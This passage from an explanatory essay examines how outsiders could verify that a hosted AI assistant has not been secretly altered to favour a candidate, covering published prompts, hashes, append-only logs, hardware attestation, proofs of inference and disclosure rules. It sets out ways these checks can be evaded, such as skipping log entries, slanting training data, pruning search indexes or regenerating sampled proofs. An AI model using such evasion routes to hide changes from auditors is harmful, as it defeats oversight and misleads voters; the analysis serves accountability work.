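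But the published prompt is incomplete. When Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a feature that the prompt didn't mention, the model described additional instructions for memory, web search and citations. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but he had also found unpublished tool descriptions in 2025. An instruction to prefer certain newspapers would naturally go in the web search instructions, which outsiders can't read.

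Outsiders also can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. Even if an assistant recites it word for word, the assistant may have a second instruction that it doesn't recite, and the recited text may not come from its actual prompt. In July 2025, Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's $300-a-month version, appeared to be hiding its prompt. Willison later added that this might have been a display fault, and that a prompt someone had extracted might have come from Grok's web searches.

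For a stricter test, an auditor could give the published prompt to the same model through the API and compare its answers with the app's. However, the unpublished blocks would also affect the app's answers, so a difference wouldn't prove tampering. Publishing the prompt is most useful when someone inside the company can see the real one, because an employee who finds a different text on the servers can report a specific false statement.

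### Hashes and public logs

A hash can identify the exact files of a model, just as it can identify an auditor's exact list of questions, because changing a single weight produces a different hash. The hosting company Replicate labels each version of a model with a hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who records the hash can check later that Replicate still offers the identical version. Abraham and Bucknall found no stronger link between version label and model at any other company.

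With a closed model, a user can't compute the model file's hash because she doesn't have the file. She has to trust the company's claim that the file with that hash produced her answer.

A hash of the weights also leaves out everything else that shapes an answer. The company could hash the weights, prompt, filters and routing rules separately, then hash the list of results, so that even one new sentence in the prompt would change the final hash. The prompt could stay secret until an auditor asked for it, provided the company added a long random number to it before hashing. Otherwise, outsiders could guess the wording and test their guesses by hashing them.

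The company could still give the auditor one hash and users another, or later delete an inconvenient hash. A public append-only log makes both harder. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains that depends on every entry. To prove that a release is among a million entries, the company has to supply only about 20 hashes, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. If someone rewrites an old entry, the final hash no longer matches the copies other people saved. Those people have to compare their copies with each other, because the company could otherwise keep two logs and show auditors the clean one.

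A log doesn't stop anyone from skipping it. Someone who edits a prompt at 3:15 a.m. can simply make no entry.

### Hardware attestation

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, closes this loophole by having the phone check the server before sending anything. In outline:

1. The server's security hardware computes hashes of the software as it loads.
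2. It signs those hashes with a key that the server's operators can't copy.
3. The phone checks the signature and looks for the hashes in a public append-only log.
4. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request so that only that server can read it.

The signed statement is called an attestation. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software image of every production version. According to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024), researchers can inspect these releases, run them on a Mac and test the log for consistency.

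In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using chips from NVIDIA and Intel. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that for components that could leak users' data, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors. A single dishonest vendor therefore shouldn't be able to fake the result. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

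Apple built these protections for privacy, but they would also obstruct some kinds of tampering. If an employee changed the software on a running server, the check would fail. Apple also requires that nobody be able to single out a particular user's requests. That should make it harder to give altered answers only to selected voters, unless their questions reveal who they are. Apple could still approve a slanted release, since it decides which software its devices trust. Researchers might find an instruction about Marsh in the published files, but they couldn't spot a slant in the model by reading its billions of weights.

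Several AI assistants now use similar technology. Moxie Marlinspike, co-founder of the messaging app Signal, launched Confer in December 2025. Dataconomy's *Signal co-founder launches privacy-focused AI service Confer* (2026) reports that it runs its model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor, and uses remote attestation. Meta uses the same kind of processing for Incognito Chat, a private way to use Meta AI. The hardware is meant to stop unauthorized people from altering the code as well as reading conversations, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*. In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz welcomes the design but calls its verifiable transparency "still partial". Google uses attestation for some features that run Gemini models in the cloud (Google's *Private AI Compute*). By contrast, Abraham and Bucknall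 found no way to verify what any of the nine companies serves through its ordinary API.

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, published by the consultancy noze, notes that NVIDIA does not claim to protect its H100 chip against sophisticated physical attacks. The owner of a data centre is a plausible suspect and has physical access to every chip there. Google's system runs on chips Google designed, so if someone suspected Google of tampering, the evidence in its favour would come from its own hardware.

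Such privacy systems also keep no record of conversations on the server, so a regulator couldn't later demand stored answers like the search records that helped to decide the Google Shopping case. Users could save their own copies, and *AEX* (2026) describes a way for an API to sign each answer together with the request. A signature would show that a saved answer was genuine, which a screenshot can't do. But it wouldn't rule out hidden prompts or retrieval, and a dishonest company could still sign a tilted answer.

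### Proofs of the computation itself

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip maker. The company publishes a code that commits it to a particular set of weights. When the model answers, the company expresses the model's arithmetic as a very large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. Random challenges make it practically impossible to pass with false numbers. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns nothing about the weights except that those weights produced this answer from this input.

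Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one takes a lot of computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, found that proving one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. The systems they reviewed need about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds to prove each token, so a 500-token answer would take between ten seconds and seven and a half minutes. One system cited in *DiFR* needed 2,646 seconds per token in 2025, or about 15 days for an answer of the same length. The models and computers differ, so the comparison shows only a rough trend.

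The fastest figure comes from the company Attestable, for Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. As noze points out, Attestable hadn't disclosed its proof system by 12 August 2026, so outsiders couldn't judge whether someone could forge its proofs.

Xia and colleagues suggest that a company commit to each computation as it happens and later prove only a random sample. If a proof takes 300 times as much computation as an answer, proving one answer in 10,000 adds 3% to the total. Out of a billion answers, the company would prove 100,000. If an edit affected one answer in 25,000, the sample would include about four affected answers on average, and the chance of including at least one would be 98%. The company couldn't produce a valid proof for an answer that came from a prompt or model it hadn't committed to.

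Someone outside the company would have to pick the sample, and only after the company had committed itself. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the company likewise commits to a record of the model's internal activity before the auditor sends her query, which prevents it from answering her with one model while serving users another. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds for a whole run, while zkLLM, an older system, took 388 seconds to prove one. The newer method is faster because it reveals only a path through the network instead of proving the whole computation.

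*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system closer to what a tampering investigator would want, because it also commits the company to its hidden prompt without revealing the prompt. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than any leading assistant, took 450 seconds.

The system checks only random samples, and at the default settings a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer without breaking the guarantee. Lowering that limit to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. Suppose someone changes one token in 100, which could be enough to bias a comparison. With 105 random token checks, the system would miss the edit about 35% of the time ($0.99^{105}$), and the company could generate new proofs until one passed. Song states that the system does not protect against small changes to the output.

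### One tampered answer, with every check in place

Suppose a company adopts all of these measures. An auditor clears its assistant on 1 March, and the hashes of every component go into a public log. Phones connect only to servers running logged software, and the company proves that the logged system produced a random sample of its answers. In May, a voter asks who has the better housing plan.

| What someone did to help Marsh | Result of the checks |
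|---|---|
| Edited the prompt on a running server | The hash isn't in the log, so the phone doesn't connect |
| Swapped in altered weights | The phone doesn't connect |
| Put the instruction in an approved release | Every check passes, but the log has a dated entry that an auditor can look up |
| Removed a newspaper from the search index | Every check passes |
| Slanted the training data before 1 March | Every check passes |

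The search index is a database outside the attested server, and it changes constantly as software collects new pages. If somebody removes the newspaper that investigated Marsh, the assistant receives ten other pages and summarizes them accurately. A proof of computation doesn't check those pages, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of what outside tools return. Hashing the whole index wouldn't help much, because an honest index also gets a new hash after every update. The company could instead log the list of blocked sites and the pages used for each answer. Auditors could then compare those pages with an independent search engine's results.

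Changes to the sources an assistant relies on are even harder to cover. Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, stopped reviewing edits in April 2026 without telling anyone, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). The maintenance of a source used by any assistant that relied on Grokipedia would have changed, even though the assistant itself had not.

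If the skew was in the training data from the start, every voter gets the same slanted model the auditor received, even with an intact chain of custody. The hash proves only that it is the model in which she found no fault. Forethought proposes that companies keep tamper-proof records of all training data. Investigators who later suspected a slant could search those records for a large batch of pro-Marsh articles. The company would have to start keeping the records before the tampering, and they still wouldn't show why someone chose those articles.

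### Rules on when to disclose a change

Existing rules often require companies to report "material" or "substantial" changes without saying clearly what counts. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger:

- **Capability:** a model becomes much more capable, changes markedly in what it refuses, or gains a dangerous ability. The company must evaluate it again.
- **Drift:** answers to a large set of fixed questions move beyond a threshold. The company must update its documentation.
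- **Component:** the company changes a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing rule or similar part. It must log the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger would do the most against covert tampering, since it applies even when the weights stay the same and no measurement has found a shift. But if the reporting deadline were 30 days, someone could insert a pro-Marsh instruction two weeks before the election, remove it on the night of the vote and disclose both changes afterwards. During a campaign, the deadline should be a few hours.

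Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object to the cost, the extra exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes. Keeping a log of components should be fairly cheap, because a well-run company already records what it deploys. Repeating full evaluations would cost much more, so the capability threshold shouldn't be too low.

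Companies can also object that publishing a safety filter's rules would help people evade it. This is a good reason to withhold the text, but not to hide the fact that it changed. A company could immediately publish the date of the change, the type of component and a hash of the text, then show the text itself to a regulator or vetted auditor on request.

A company that changes 20 components a day would also add 7,300 entries to its log each year, and a reader could easily miss the one that matters. Automated summaries like Willison's would help, as would statistical change tests, which could direct auditors to the entries from the day the answers changed. Companies might evade the drift trigger by keeping answers to the official questions steady while other answers drift. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, but they don't expect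 this to solve the problem entirely.

Someone secretly trying to tilt an election won't report the edit, but the rule would still make them easier to punish. A regulator who found the edit in the company's records would only have to prove that nobody had disclosed it, not that it was meant to help Marsh.
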